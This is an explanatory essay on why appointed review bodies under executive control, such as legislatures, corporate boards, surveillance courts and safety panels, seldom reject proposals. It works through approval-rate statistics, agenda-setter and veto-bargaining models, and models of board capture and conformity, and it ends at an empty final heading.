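# Why appointed review bodies under executive control rarely reject proposals placed before them

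## What these bodies are and how their approvals are counted

Governments, companies, universities and AI developers often need approval from a group such as a legislature, board of directors, ethics committee or safety panel before they can act. In many cases the person who wants the approval also picked the group's members or decides which questions reach them. Such groups seldom refuse anything. Critics call them rubber stamps, meaning that they approve proposals routinely and have no influence on them. Members tend to reply that they raised their objections before the vote.

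Both views appeared in Thailand, where the leader of a military junta had appointed every member of the National Legislative Assembly. Khaosod English's *Assembly's Lopsided Votes Are Feature, Not Bug* reported that the legal-reform group iLaw had examined the assembly's voting records and found that 77% of 292 bills passed their final reading without a single vote against. Wallop Tangkananuwat, a member who often disputed the details of bills on the floor, called the figure misleading. He said members argued and made amendments in the earlier readings, then by custom showed a united front once they had settled their differences. The iLaw researcher, Narongsak Niamsorn, thought the members were "afraid to show conflict". A count of final votes cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what happened before those votes.

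### Executive control and its five levers

The proposer is the person or office that submits a proposal, such as a government, a chief executive, a research team or the management of an AI developer. A review body is a group whose approval the proposal formally needs, or whose advice the proposer must seek, before the proposal goes ahead. Executive control is the proposer's power over the review body, exercised through appointment, dismissal, agenda, information and budget.

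A proposer can hold one of these powers without the others. OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* treats each separately for the public bodies that check a government's budget plans and forecasts. It recommends that countries select the leaders of such a body on merit and without regard to party, and fix in law the length of their terms and the criteria for dismissing them. It also recommends that the body decide its own work programme, receive money in proportion to its tasks, and have full and timely access to the government's data and assumptions.

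Governments have not always given up all five. Von Trapp, Lienert and Wehner (2016) noted in *Principles for independent fiscal institutions and case studies* that Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer served "during pleasure", so the prime minister could in effect remove the officer without cause. Hungary's fiscal council, set up in 2009, lost much of its funding and staff capacity at the end of 2010. Chile's advisory council began work in 2013 and had new members after the next elections. In Belgium, the finance minister formally chaired the council that advised on public finances.

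Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals reach the review body, when and in what form they arrive, and whether its members may amend them. Costa Rican presidents, for example, have been able to choose which bills the legislature may take up in extraordinary sessions, though they have few other constitutional powers over lawmaking.

The executive's control over what reviewers are told is harder to see from outside, and it can influence reviewers who are independent in every other respect. A judge who sees only the facts that favour a request may well approve it, even if she is free to refuse. The United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government requests for secret surveillance orders, and the chief justice, not the executive, designates its judges. In December 2019 its presiding judge issued an order, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted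 to the FISC* (Collyer, 2019), in response to reports that FBI personnel had given false information to the Justice Department lawyers who handle such requests, and had withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case. The order concerned four applications to watch one American citizen.

### One hundred proposals

The usual summary of a review body's conduct is its approval rate, the number of proposals approved divided by the number formally submitted. For legislatures, the standard version is the box score, the approval rate of a chief executive's bills in the lower house. *Measuring Chief Executives' Statutory Performance* (Saiegh 2011) compares it to a batting average in baseball. An approval rate also depends on timing.

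Suppose a proposer's staff think up 100 proposals in a year. Eighty are sound and 20 are bad, meaning that an informed and disinterested reviewer would refuse them. The staff draft each proposal and sound out the reviewers informally. The proposer then submits it, the reviewers may amend it, they vote, and the proposer puts it into effect. The 80 sound proposals pass every stage. The table shows what happens to the 20 bad ones.

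| What happens to the 20 bad proposals | Submitted | Approved | Approval rate | Bad proposals that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff drop them while drafting | 80 | 80 | 100% | 0 |
| Reviewers object informally and the proposer never submits them | 80 | 80 | 100% | 0 |
| The proposer submits them, then withdraws them | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| Reviewers amend them until they are sound, then approve them | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
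| Reviewers vote them down | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| Reviewers approve them, but the proposer never carries them out | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Reviewers approve them and the proposer carries them out | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20 |

An approval rate of 100% could result from excellent screening or from no screening at all. A rate of 80% is more informative because it shows that someone stopped some proposals after submission.

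Real bodies mix these routes, which makes their approval rates even harder to interpret. Suppose staff drop 12 of the 20 bad proposals in drafting, the proposer withdraws five more after a quiet word with a reviewer, and the reviewers vote down the last three. The proposer has submitted 83 proposals and won approval for 80, a rate of 96%. A captive body that receives all 100 and refuses three bad ones for the sake of appearances has a rate of 97%, but it has let 17 bad proposals take effect.

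Staff may drop a proposal in drafting because they expect the reviewers to object. This is an anticipated reaction, and it means the reviewers influenced the outcome without doing anything. But staff may also drop a proposal because they think it is a poor idea, in which case the reviewers had no influence. The paperwork is usually the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers deserve credit.

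### The denominator problem

Approval rates leave out proposals that nobody submits, and this denominator problem affects the surveillance court's figures. In 2013, when the press was citing official statistics that put the court's approval rate above 99%, the presiding judge wrote to the Senate to explain what those statistics covered (Walton (2013), in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, with an earlier letter enclosed). The government normally sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days ahead. A staff lawyer at the court examines it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add information, amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or abandon it. The approval rate covers only final applications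 on which the court acted.

The court had just begun to record how often its questions led to changes. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted ended with substantive changes, excluding corrections of typing errors. The figure comes from Walton, who headed the court while it was under public attack, and he conceded that it can be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Still, it is far higher than the figure of less than 1%. Walton also noted that between 2008 and 2012, judges who handled ordinary criminal wiretaps declined to authorise five of 13,593 requests. Prosecutors do not appoint those judges, so a high approval rate is not enough to show control.

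Researchers can rarely count proposals that are never submitted. Sweden is an exception, because its ministers often begin work on a law by appointing a commission of inquiry, which publishes a report with concrete legislative proposals. The cabinet then decides whether to turn them into a bill. *Parliamentary Control of Ministerial Policymaking* (Holmgren and Dahlström 2024) lists all 4,489 commissions from 1975 to 2022 and uses a search of every government bill for references to them. Elections moved parliament to the left or right while commissions were still at work or their reports were waiting, which made it possible to compare commissions from the same minister under parliaments closer to and further from the minister's position. When the minister stood at the same left-right position as the median legislator, about 50% of commissions made it into a bill within ten years. The estimate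 fell to about 40% at a distance of two standard deviations and about 30% at four.

The Swedish government selects proposals internally, so almost none of the selection is visible on the floor of parliament. Either the cabinet blocks a minister's idea, or the minister expects to lose and gives it up. Holmgren and Dahlström point out that only a cabinet block would produce an observable veto. Between 2002 and 2018 the chamber followed its committee majority in 99% of roll-call votes, and committees accept most bills without major changes.

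The Swedish result has limits. A bill may cite a commission without adopting its proposals. The estimated chance of an eventual citation also converges on about 75% whatever the distance, so much of the effect may be that distance delays citation rather than preventing it, though citations after the tenth year are too few to be sure. The Swedish parliament can also bring down the government, which gives ministers a reason to anticipate its objections that they would not have with a panel they appointed themselves. Manow and Burkhart's *Legislative Autolimitation under Divided Government* (2004) reports similar behaviour in Germany, with evidence that governments trim their own bills when the opposition controls the second chamber.

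Proposers would never lose if they could predict perfectly what would be approved. Saiegh (2009) argues in *Political Prowess or “Lady Luck”?* that a chief executive who knew exactly what legislators would accept could tailor every bill to fit, and 100% would pass. In his sample of 39 countries between 1946 and 2000, the mean approval rate was 74.2%, and he attributes the shortfall to uncertainty about how legislators will vote. He left out the United States because its presidents do not formally introduce bills, so scholars disagree about which bills belong in the denominator.

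### What else a review body can do besides refuse

Scholars of legislatures have measured passage, success, control and influence. Saiegh observes that they sometimes use these words interchangeably, but the words mean different things. Two bodies with perfect approval rates can differ in at least five ways.

Dissent is a single member's vote or recorded opinion against a proposal, whether or not the proposal passes. A board that approves everything by five votes to four has the same approval rate as one that approves everything unanimously. Amendment is separate from dissent, and approval rates don't show it either. Two bills passed by Thailand's appointed assembly each count as one approval. In December 2016 it passed a revised Computer Crime Act by 168 votes to none, with four abstentions, despite strong public and business opposition (Khaosod English's *Computer Crime Act 2.0 Passes Unanimously*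 (2016)). It passed a bill on how to select senators by 196 to 7 after cutting the number of candidate groups from 20 to 10 and removing the planned cross-voting between them, according to Bangkok Post's *NLA passes law on selection of senators*.

Reviewers can also delay. Swedish committees have no formal veto, but they set their own timetables and can shelve a bill without rejecting it. Reviewers can also let the proposer know that a refusal is coming, prompting a withdrawal. Or they can approve on conditions, as the surveillance court does when it authorises surveillance for a shorter period than the government wanted or orders the government to report back. Approval rates count such orders as plain approvals. The court's annual reports, which began after 2015, separate conditional approvals from full ones, and the rate of full approval is considerably lower. According to emptywheel's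 *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a national-security blog, the court approved 79% of applications in full in 2016 and 70% in 2017, while outright rejections rose from 8 to 18.

Each of these measures is flawed as a substitute for the approval rate. Amendments can be trivial or come from the proposer, members may dissent for show when the outcome is not in doubt, and conditions can be boilerplate. Nearly all published counts also give a technical correction the same weight as a change to the constitution.

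### Five explanations

Political scientists and economists have formally modelled several explanations for why reviewers under executive control reject so few proposals, but each can be stated in a sentence.

1. The members agree with the proposer, because the proposer chose people who would.
2. The proposer submits only what it expects to pass, and changes or drops the rest.
3. The members defer, which is to say that they approve because they trust the proposer's judgement and not because they have assessed the proposal themselves.
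4. The members have objections but keep quiet, because speaking up could cost them their seat, their income or their standing with colleagues.
5. The proposals are good, and a careful outsider would approve them too.

These can all be true of the same body, and all are consistent with the 77% figure. In the Thai case, Wallop offered something close to the second. He thought the assembly had dealt with objections before the final vote, though there the members made the amendments themselves. Narongsak offered the first and the fourth. He pointed out that 221 of the 248 members were soldiers, police officers or government officials, and he thought they were afraid.

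One explanation can also lead to another. In the earlier example, the proposer's staff screen out all 20 bad proposals in drafting. A reviewer who approves the remaining 80 without reading them makes no mistakes, and after a few years her trust is reasonable. If the staff then stop screening, she approves all 100 out of habit and 20 bad ones take effect, but the approval rate is still 100%.

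## Formal models of agenda control

Of the five explanations, economists and political scientists have worked out in particular detail the idea that proposers submit only what they expect to pass. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real committee, but they show exactly how much influence a reviewer has when she approves everything. Depending on the values assumed, she can have a great deal of influence or none.

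### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Most formal models of agenda control build on *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). Romer and Rosenthal had in mind American school districts where a superintendent or board proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. The residents cannot propose their own budget. If they vote no, they get the status quo, a fallback that the law has fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

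Suppose every possible policy is a point on a line, such as an amount of spending. The status quo is q, and the reviewer's favourite policy, her ideal point, is r. She judges a policy only by its distance from r, so she accepts anything at least as close to r as q is. When q is below r, she accepts anything from q to 2r − q. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer wants to spend as much as possible. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) gives the proposer an ideal point too, which makes the arithmetic easier.

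Suppose the status quo is q = 0, the reviewer's preferred policy is r = 3, and the proposer wants 10. The reviewer accepts anything between 0 and 6, so the proposer offers 6 and she approves it. She gains nothing, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The model assumes that she approves when she is indifferent, though people in laboratory bargaining games often refuse such stingy offers. Her power to refuse still affects the outcome, because without it the proposer would choose 10.

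Now suppose r = 6. The reviewer accepts anything up to 12, so the proposer gets the 10 it wanted and the reviewer's power to refuse has no effect on the outcome. The approval rate is 100% for both reviewers, although the first reviewer's power to refuse cut the proposal from 10 to 6.

The status quo matters as much as the reviewer's preferences. If the reviewer's ideal point is r = 3, a status quo of 2 limits the proposer to 4, while a status quo of −2 lets the proposer go as high as 8. Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would choose the new bridge's size without regard to the old one's condition.

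The same logic made Romer and Rosenthal doubtful about zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but they thought it might instead strengthen agencies whose work legislators would never let lapse, because the alternative to the agency's figure would be no programme at all. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixed the outcome of a rejection. A proposer that controls timing can deliberately make that outcome worse, for example by bringing a plan to the board the day before the money runs out.

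A committee that votes by majority works in much the same way. Suppose three members have ideal points of 1, 3 and 8, and accept offers up to 2, 6 and 16. The proposer needs two votes, so it offers 6. The member at 1 dissents on this and every similar proposal without affecting the result. The middle member is decisive because all three judge policies only by distance from their ideal points. In the bridge example, voters don't judge by distance alone, and the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge improves.

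Rosenthal himself later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". According to *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal 2012), predicting an outcome requires specifying what the proposer and the voters want, the rules of the process, who knows what, and whether the voters look ahead. Outsiders rarely know all of this about a company's internal panel, so the model is more useful for showing what a given approval rate could mean than for predicting what such a panel will do.

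### When the reviewer may amend

Romer and Rosenthal's voters can only accept or reject a proposal, which legislatures call a closed rule. Under an open rule, the reviewer may amend the proposal first. In the original example, she would change the 6 to 3, her favourite, and approve that. The proposer wanted 10 but prefers 3 to the status quo of 0, so it still submits, and the record again contains one proposal and one approval. In a committee, amendments move the result towards the median member's preference, although Saiegh notes that some models result in a compromise between the median legislator and the executive.

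The right to amend is therefore worth three units of policy to this reviewer, which is a reason to examine what the rules let a panel do to a proposal before examining its rejection rate.

Repeated proposals can shift power back to the proposer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a proposer who makes a series of offers to a group of voters, each tailored to the policy that the last vote left in place. Although the voters anticipate later offers and the proposer cannot make binding promises about them, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point. The result requires preferences to be "manipulable", which roughly means that there is always some change that both she and a majority would like. This condition holds when policy has several dimensions, or when there is something to divide among the voters. By contrast, Cameron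 and McCarty report a proof that when policy has one dimension, there is one reviewer, and both sides know each other's preferences, the proposer makes the same offer however many rounds there are.

### Why a fully informed proposer never loses

In all these examples the proposer knows what the reviewer will accept, and the reviewer never refuses. This is an instance of the Hicks paradox, named after the economist John Hicks. Strikes, wars and vetoes cause losses that both sides could avoid if they knew the outcome in advance and agreed to it at the start. Under full information, then, a refusal makes no sense. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we cannot infer how much power the presidential veto gives from the number of vetoes.

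In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) made a similar argument without mathematics. He recounts a conversation in which Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, where public opinion had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move and avoided moves they would have had to take back. He also blamed such anticipation for Britain's hesitation before the First World War. The foreign secretary, Grey, believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it would fight alongside France and Russia.

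Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Later writers often call it a law and use it less cautiously than he did. Under his rule, an observer who has seen at least one decision reversed can infer that whoever forced the reversal probably has wider influence. Crowe's Venezuelan case includes such a reversal, so the rule makes it evidence against Crowe's own conclusion. The rule does not apply to a panel that has never forced a change. Such a panel may still be influential, as the reviewer who cut the proposal from 10 to 6 was, but its defenders need other evidence.

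In the model, if the reviewer's ideal point moves from 3 to 4, the best offer rises from 6 to 8. If a panel has influence, a change of members should therefore change what the proposer submits, the kind of effect Holmgren and Dahlström looked for in Sweden. The test works in only one direction, however. If a reviewer at 6 gives way to one at 7, the proposer offers 10 to both. Proposals that stay the same after a change of members could mean that the panel is powerless, or that its old and new members all agreed with the proposer.

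Kiewiet and McCubbins applied this reasoning to American federal spending in a study that Cameron and McCarty describe. They argued that the veto gives a president a lot of power when he wants to spend less than Congress does but very little when he wants to spend more, because a veto would leave him with even less money. Their analysis of appropriations supported this. The same formal power can therefore be strong or nearly worthless, depending on the direction in which the reviewer's preferences differ from the proposer's.

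A proposer sometimes does best by submitting nothing. Suppose the status quo is 4, with the reviewer still at 3 and the proposer at 10. The reviewer would refuse anything above 4. She would accept a move down to 3, but the proposer has no reason to suggest it. The proposer therefore submits nothing, which political scientists call gatekeeping, and the status quo stands without a vote. Saiegh (2014) writes in *LawMaking* that a government that knows it lacks the votes can hold a bill back and save face.

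### How uncertainty produces refusals

Romer and Rosenthal left uncertainty out of their first article, then included uncertain turnout the following year in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). Uncertainty about what the reviewer will accept is enough for refusals to occur in the model.

The status quo is still 0 and the proposer's ideal is still 10, but the proposer now knows only that r is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 5. An offer of b passes if r is at least b/2, which has probability (5 − b/2)/4 for any offer between 2 and 10. An offer of 2 always passes, so the average policy is 2. An offer of 6 passes half the time, for an average of 3. A proposer who cares only about the average does best with an offer of 5, which gives an average of about 3.13 even though the reviewer rejects it 37.5% of the time. A more cautious proposer would ask for less and be rejected less often.

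Suppose the proposer now learns that r is between 2 and 4. The average reviewer is the same as before, but an offer of 4 is now certain to pass. Asking for more would lower the proposer's average gain. An offer of 5, for example, would pass only 75% of the time, for an average of 3.75. The proposer therefore offers 4, and the reviewer never rejects it.

| What the proposer knows about r | Best offer | Refusals | Average policy | Reviewer's average gain over the status quo |
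|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 3 | 6 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| It is between 2 and 4 | 4 | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| It is between 1 and 5 | 5 | 37.5% | 3.13 | 1.56 |

Refusals disappear when the proposer knows the reviewer better, even though nobody has pressured her and her average views have not changed. A chief executive who has worked with the same panel for ten years may have had no proposals refused for this reason alone. The first two rows also show that the reviewer can fare very differently in two cases without refusals. When the proposer knows her limit exactly, it takes everything up to that limit. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds this more generally in a similar model: the reviewer does worst when the proposer knows her preferences completely, because it then offers her something she values no more than the status quo.

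Informal consultation before a vote can therefore help either side. When the surveillance court's staff pass on a judge's preliminary view, the government can fix a bad application or learn how much it could request and still win. Which happens depends on whether the judge reveals the standard she will enforce or the lowest one she would tolerate.

Refusals also depend on how far apart the two sides are. If the proposer had wanted only 2, every reviewer between 1 and 5 would have approved, and its uncertainty would have made no difference. Cameron and McCarty predict more vetoes when the two sides are expected to be further apart. A proposer that picks reviewers with views close to its own reduces this distance, and it probably also knows their views better.

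A clear case of miscalculation occurred in Turkey in March 2003, when parliament voted on a government bill to let 62,000 American troops into the country. Saiegh recounts that the governing party's leaders held a straw poll hours beforehand, in which only about 50 of their more than 300 members objected. The bill won 264 votes to 251 but failed, because 19 members abstained and the constitution required a majority of those present. Some members had already left to catch flights home because they thought it had passed.

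A proposer unsure of its reviewers can also offer them a choice. In the example where r is between 1 and 5, suppose it lets the reviewer pick any policy from 2 to 10. A reviewer whose ideal is below 2 picks 2, and anyone else picks her own ideal. The average policy is about 3.13, the same as with the single offer of 5, but nobody refuses, and the reviewer's average gain rises from 1.56 to about 2.88. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, work out when such menus are the proposer's best option. Sometimes the proposer should let the reviewer choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's ideal, which leaves the proposer with little bargaining power. In their model, the proposer offers less choice when it expects the reviewer to agree with it, so a friendly panel is more likely to see a single option.

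### When the reviewer cannot judge the proposal

In the models so far, the reviewer knows exactly what she is voting on, but proposers often control that information too. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), neither side knows at first which policy would be best for the reviewer, and the proposer can try to persuade her by deciding what evidence to produce. When the two sides' interests are far enough apart, even a simple test with two possible results makes the power to propose more valuable.

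Reviewers who know that the proposer chose what they see may be suspicious of it. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) give an example in which the proposer privately sees eight possible policies and puts forward one. A policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the reviewer, so it harms her if x is above 2. A policy chosen at random would benefit both sides on average. The reviewer can judge the proposal on its merits only a quarter of the time.

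If the reviewer approved every proposal she could not judge, the proposer would too often pick policies that suited only itself. But if she rejected them all, the proposer would have no reason to propose such policies, and she would then do better to approve. In equilibrium, she approves about 17% of the proposals she cannot judge. The proposer submits a policy that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, yet only 34% of its proposals pass. Both sides would be better off if the proposer could commit to submitting only mutually beneficial policies.

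A low approval rate is therefore as poor a guide to the quality of the proposals as a high one. In Ali and colleagues' example, the reviewer can safely approve proposals unread when there are three possible policies or fewer, because the proposer has little to choose from, but always approving is a mistake when there are eight. So if a real panel approves every technical proposal its members cannot follow, either they have good reason to think the proposer shares their interests, or they trust the proposer more than they should, or something other than the merits is stopping them from refusing.

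### Refusing to build a reputation

If the proposer can make a second offer, the reviewer may refuse a proposal she prefers to the status quo. Charles Cameron developed this idea in his work on presidential vetoes, and Cameron and McCarty give a numerical example. I have multiplied their numbers by ten to match those above. The status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal point is 10. The reviewer is either strict, with an ideal point of 2.5, or lenient, with an ideal point of 6. The strict reviewer accepts nothing above 5.

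The proposer's first offer is 10. The lenient reviewer prefers 10 to 0, so she would accept if this were the only offer. If refusing would convince the proposer that she is strict, however, its next offer would be 5, which is much closer to what she wants. But there may be no second offer, and then she gets 0. In this example, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of a second offer is above 40%.

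Cameron's model predicts more vetoes of important bills, which are likely to come back after a veto, but fewer vetoes of these bills late in a legislative session, when no time is left to benefit from a reputation for toughness. McCarty extended the argument to a series of different bills and predicted a honeymoon period. Congress accommodates a new president early in his term, which gives him less reason to veto bills to build a reputation. Cameron and McCarty report support for these predictions in American data, though the honeymoon appears only when different parties control Congress and the presidency.

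In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), a strategic proposer may open with a policy far from what it prefers, which only the strictest reviewers would accept. A reviewer who rejects this policy reveals that she is more lenient, and the proposer can then credibly insist on policies closer to what it wants.

In another model, Congress knows the president's views but voters are uncertain about them, so Congress sends him bills it knows he will veto in order to make him look extreme to voters. Cameron and McCarty cite a study which found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vetoes result from the proposer's miscalculation. Refusals in this model still require uncertainty, but the uncertainty can be that of an outside audience, which a panel that meets in private does not have.

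In these reputation models, the reviewer keeps her position after a refusal. A president who vetoes a bill stays in office and can benefit from a better offer later, but a panel member whom the proposer can dismiss may not. If a refusal is likely to get her dismissed, a reputation for strictness is worth little to her, and she has less reason to reject a proposal she finds tolerable.

### What fifty approvals without a refusal can show

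Suppose a panel has approved 50 proposals in a row. Suppose also that 3% of the proposals it receives are bad, and that a careful panel would refuse 30% of the bad ones and amend the rest until they were sound. A careful panel would then refuse 0.9% of all proposals. If the cases are independent, its chance of refusing none of the 50 is 0.991 to the power of 50, or about 64%, compared with 100% for a panel that never refuses anything.

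After 50 approvals in a row, someone who initially thought the two kinds of panel equally likely should put the chance that this panel is the kind that never refuses at 61%, a small change from 50%. The record would have to reach 332 approvals in a row before a careful panel had less than a 5% chance of producing it.

The answer depends heavily on the two assumed percentages, as the table shows.

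| Share of submissions that are bad | Share of bad ones a careful panel refuses | Its chance of no refusals in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30% | 96% |
| 3% | 30% | 64% |
| 3% | 90% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.005% |

If an outsider has good evidence that a fifth of the submissions were bad, a record with no rejections is strong evidence that the panel fails to stop bad proposals, unless it deals with nearly all of them by amendment. Without such evidence, the outsider can infer very little from the record. The share of bad proposals in the first column also depends partly on the panel, since strict and well-known standards may deter enough of them to cut that share from 3% to 0.3%.

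## Formal models of chosen and deferring reviewers

In the setter model, a proposer takes its reviewers as given and adjusts the proposal until they will accept it. A proposer with executive control can also pick reviewers who already like what it plans to do, or make reviewers worse off if they object. Reviewers who trust a proposer may also approve its plans despite their own doubts. Economists have modelled all of this, mostly to study company boards.

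### Picking a five-member panel

Suppose a five-member panel decides by majority, so it refuses a proposal when at least three members object. If each member independently objects to 40% of proposals, the panel refuses 31.7% of them. If the proposer instead picks members who each object to 10%, the panel refuses 0.9%. Each member objects a quarter as often, but the panel refuses only about one thirty-seventh as many proposals, because a refusal requires at least three members to object to the same proposal and each objection is less likely.

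The proposer can get most of this effect without choosing the whole panel. If three members each object to 10% of proposals and the other two each object to 40%, the panel refuses 5.7%. If the three never object, the panel refuses nothing, even if the other two object every time.

These figures are based on members objecting independently, which is unlikely, since they read the same documents and may notice the same flaw. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a routine proposal and a 55% chance of objecting to a contentious one, and one proposal in ten is contentious. Members still object to 10% of proposals on average, but the panel now refuses 6.0%, almost all of them contentious. If the members always agree, the panel refuses 10%, as one member would alone.

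| Panel | Proposals with at least one objection | Proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each member objects to 40%, independently | 92% | 31.7% |
| Three members object to 10% and two to 40%, independently | 74% | 5.7% |
| Each member objects to 10%, independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| Each member objects to 10% on average, mostly to contentious proposals | 30% | 6.0% |
| Each member objects to 10%, and all five always agree | 10% | 10% |

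Correlation matters less for members who object to 40% of proposals. If the members of a hand-picked panel think so alike that they always agree, the panel refuses 40% of proposals, compared with 31.7% if they object for unrelated reasons. The panel that refuses more may not be a better safeguard, because five people who always agree catch no more bad proposals than one of them would alone.

The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the hand-picked panel makes worse decisions. If the members who objected to 40% of proposals were mostly blocking sound ones, replacing them improved the panel's decisions.

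### Why successful chief executives get friendlier boards

Chief executives often influence who joins the board, yet boards sometimes dismiss them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, tried to explain how both can be true. In their model, a chief executive of uncertain ability runs the company for a while, and the directors judge him by the results. They can replace him, or keep him and negotiate over his pay and who fills empty board seats. Later they decide whether to pay for more information about his ability, which might lead them to dismiss him. The more independent the directors are, the more willing they are to pay for it. The chief executive values the job for more than its salary, so he prefers less independent directors.

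Good results give a chief executive bargaining power, because the company would struggle to find someone as able. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why he uses it to change the board more than to raise his pay. The directors start out thinking their level of independence is about right, so a small move away from it does them little harm, whereas every extra dollar of pay costs them a full dollar. For example, if their loss grows with the square of the move, a move of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01, while a pay rise of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.1.

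The main predictions are that boards become less independent after success and as a chief executive's tenure lengthens, and more independent after poor results. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) lists eight predictions of the model and reports strong evidence for five, including these. Hermalin and Weisbach knew of no tests of the other three. They were assessing their own model, and the later evidence on tenure is mixed. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and colleagues found less independent boards where the chief executive had served longer, while Baker and Gompers found no significant relationship.

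The model describes whether directors investigate the chief executive, and applying it to votes on his proposals is a further inference. If it does apply, a board may reject very few proposals because the chief executive's earlier plans worked and he used the credit to get friendlier directors. His current plans may well be good too. But one of the model's untested predictions is that governance arrangements persist for a long time, in which case a friendly board could remain in place after his performance declines.

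### Directors who can lose their seats

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modelled directors who already have doubts and must decide whether to voice them. His board has two members, and the chief executive can eject them. Each director privately receives some information about management's quality. A director who reveals bad news risks her seat if she is in the minority. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, report that directors in Warther's model are reluctant to oppose management and that votes in its favour are often unanimous.

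Suppose a director thinks a proposal is bad, and stopping it is worth 1 to her. If she objects and her colleague joins her, they stop the proposal and she keeps her seat. If her colleague sides with management, the proposal passes and she loses her seat. She thinks there is a 70% chance that her colleague shares her doubts and will say so. Objecting gives her an expected gain of 0.7 and a 30% chance of losing her seat, so she is better off objecting only if the seat is worth less than about 2.3 to her.

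But her colleague is making the same calculation. If each director expects the other to keep quiet, she sees no chance of support and won't object, no matter how little she values her seat. Two directors can therefore unanimously approve a proposal that both know is bad.

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extended the idea to boards of any size that vote on whether to keep the chief executive. In their model, directors own shares, so they lose money if they keep a bad chief executive. A director who votes to remove him is penalised if he stays, for example by losing her nomination for another term. Directors can share their information before the vote, but the chief executive may find out who criticised him.

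In this model, a director with bad news reports it only if the expected cost of speaking up is small enough relative to the loss on her shares. Suppose the chief executive is equally likely to be good or bad, and each director's information is right 70% of the time. Under Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's formula, directors will report bad news if the expected cost is no more than 75% of the share loss on a board of three, 59% on a board of five and 51% on a board of nine. If the expected cost is higher, every director reports good news and votes to keep him, whatever she knows. A larger board has more information in total, but each director needs more allies before she can safely act on hers.

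Directors who work for the company know more about the chief executive than outsiders do, but they have more to lose by opposing him. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu conclude that the best board has as many insiders as possible while keeping enough outsiders for everyone to vote honestly.

After strong published results, a director with private doubts expects her colleagues to support the chief executive, so she may keep quiet when she would otherwise have spoken up. Bad public news makes her more confident that others will join her if she objects. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu use this to explain why some boards wait until losses are obvious to everyone before they act.

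They argue that the same reasoning applies to proposals such as takeovers, provided an objecting director suffers less when the majority objects too. They also doubt that a secret ballot would be enough to protect directors, because a chief executive who can't identify the dissenters can try to replace the whole board.

### Reports that match the superior's opinion

A report can be slanted even if nobody threatens its author. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers firms that cannot measure a worker's performance objectively and rely on a supervisor's judgement instead. The worker then has a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. Prendergast argues that this follows from the firm's own attempt to make her work hard.

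Suppose an analyst must report whether a project is safe, and it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Her superior's first impression is right 70% of the time. If she investigates properly, her finding is right 80% of the time. Nobody will learn the truth for years, so the firm pays her a bonus when her report matches the superior's impression.

A bonus for matching the executive's impression works fairly well if the reviewer doesn't know what he thinks. An honest report after a proper investigation matches his impression 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess, so the bonus rewards effort. But once she learns his opinion, she can match it every time without investigating. He then relies on a judgement that is right 70% of the time instead of 80%, and he may think that two people reached it separately.

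Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also expects the urge to conform to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms need not choose between effort and honesty, because an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both.

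Review panels often depend on staff who work for the proposer. If those staff have learned what their manager wants to hear, bad news may never reach the panel. Panel members who hope for reappointment can also have reason to tell the proposer what he wants to hear, if he judges their work by whether it seems sensible to him.

### Do friendly boards learn more?

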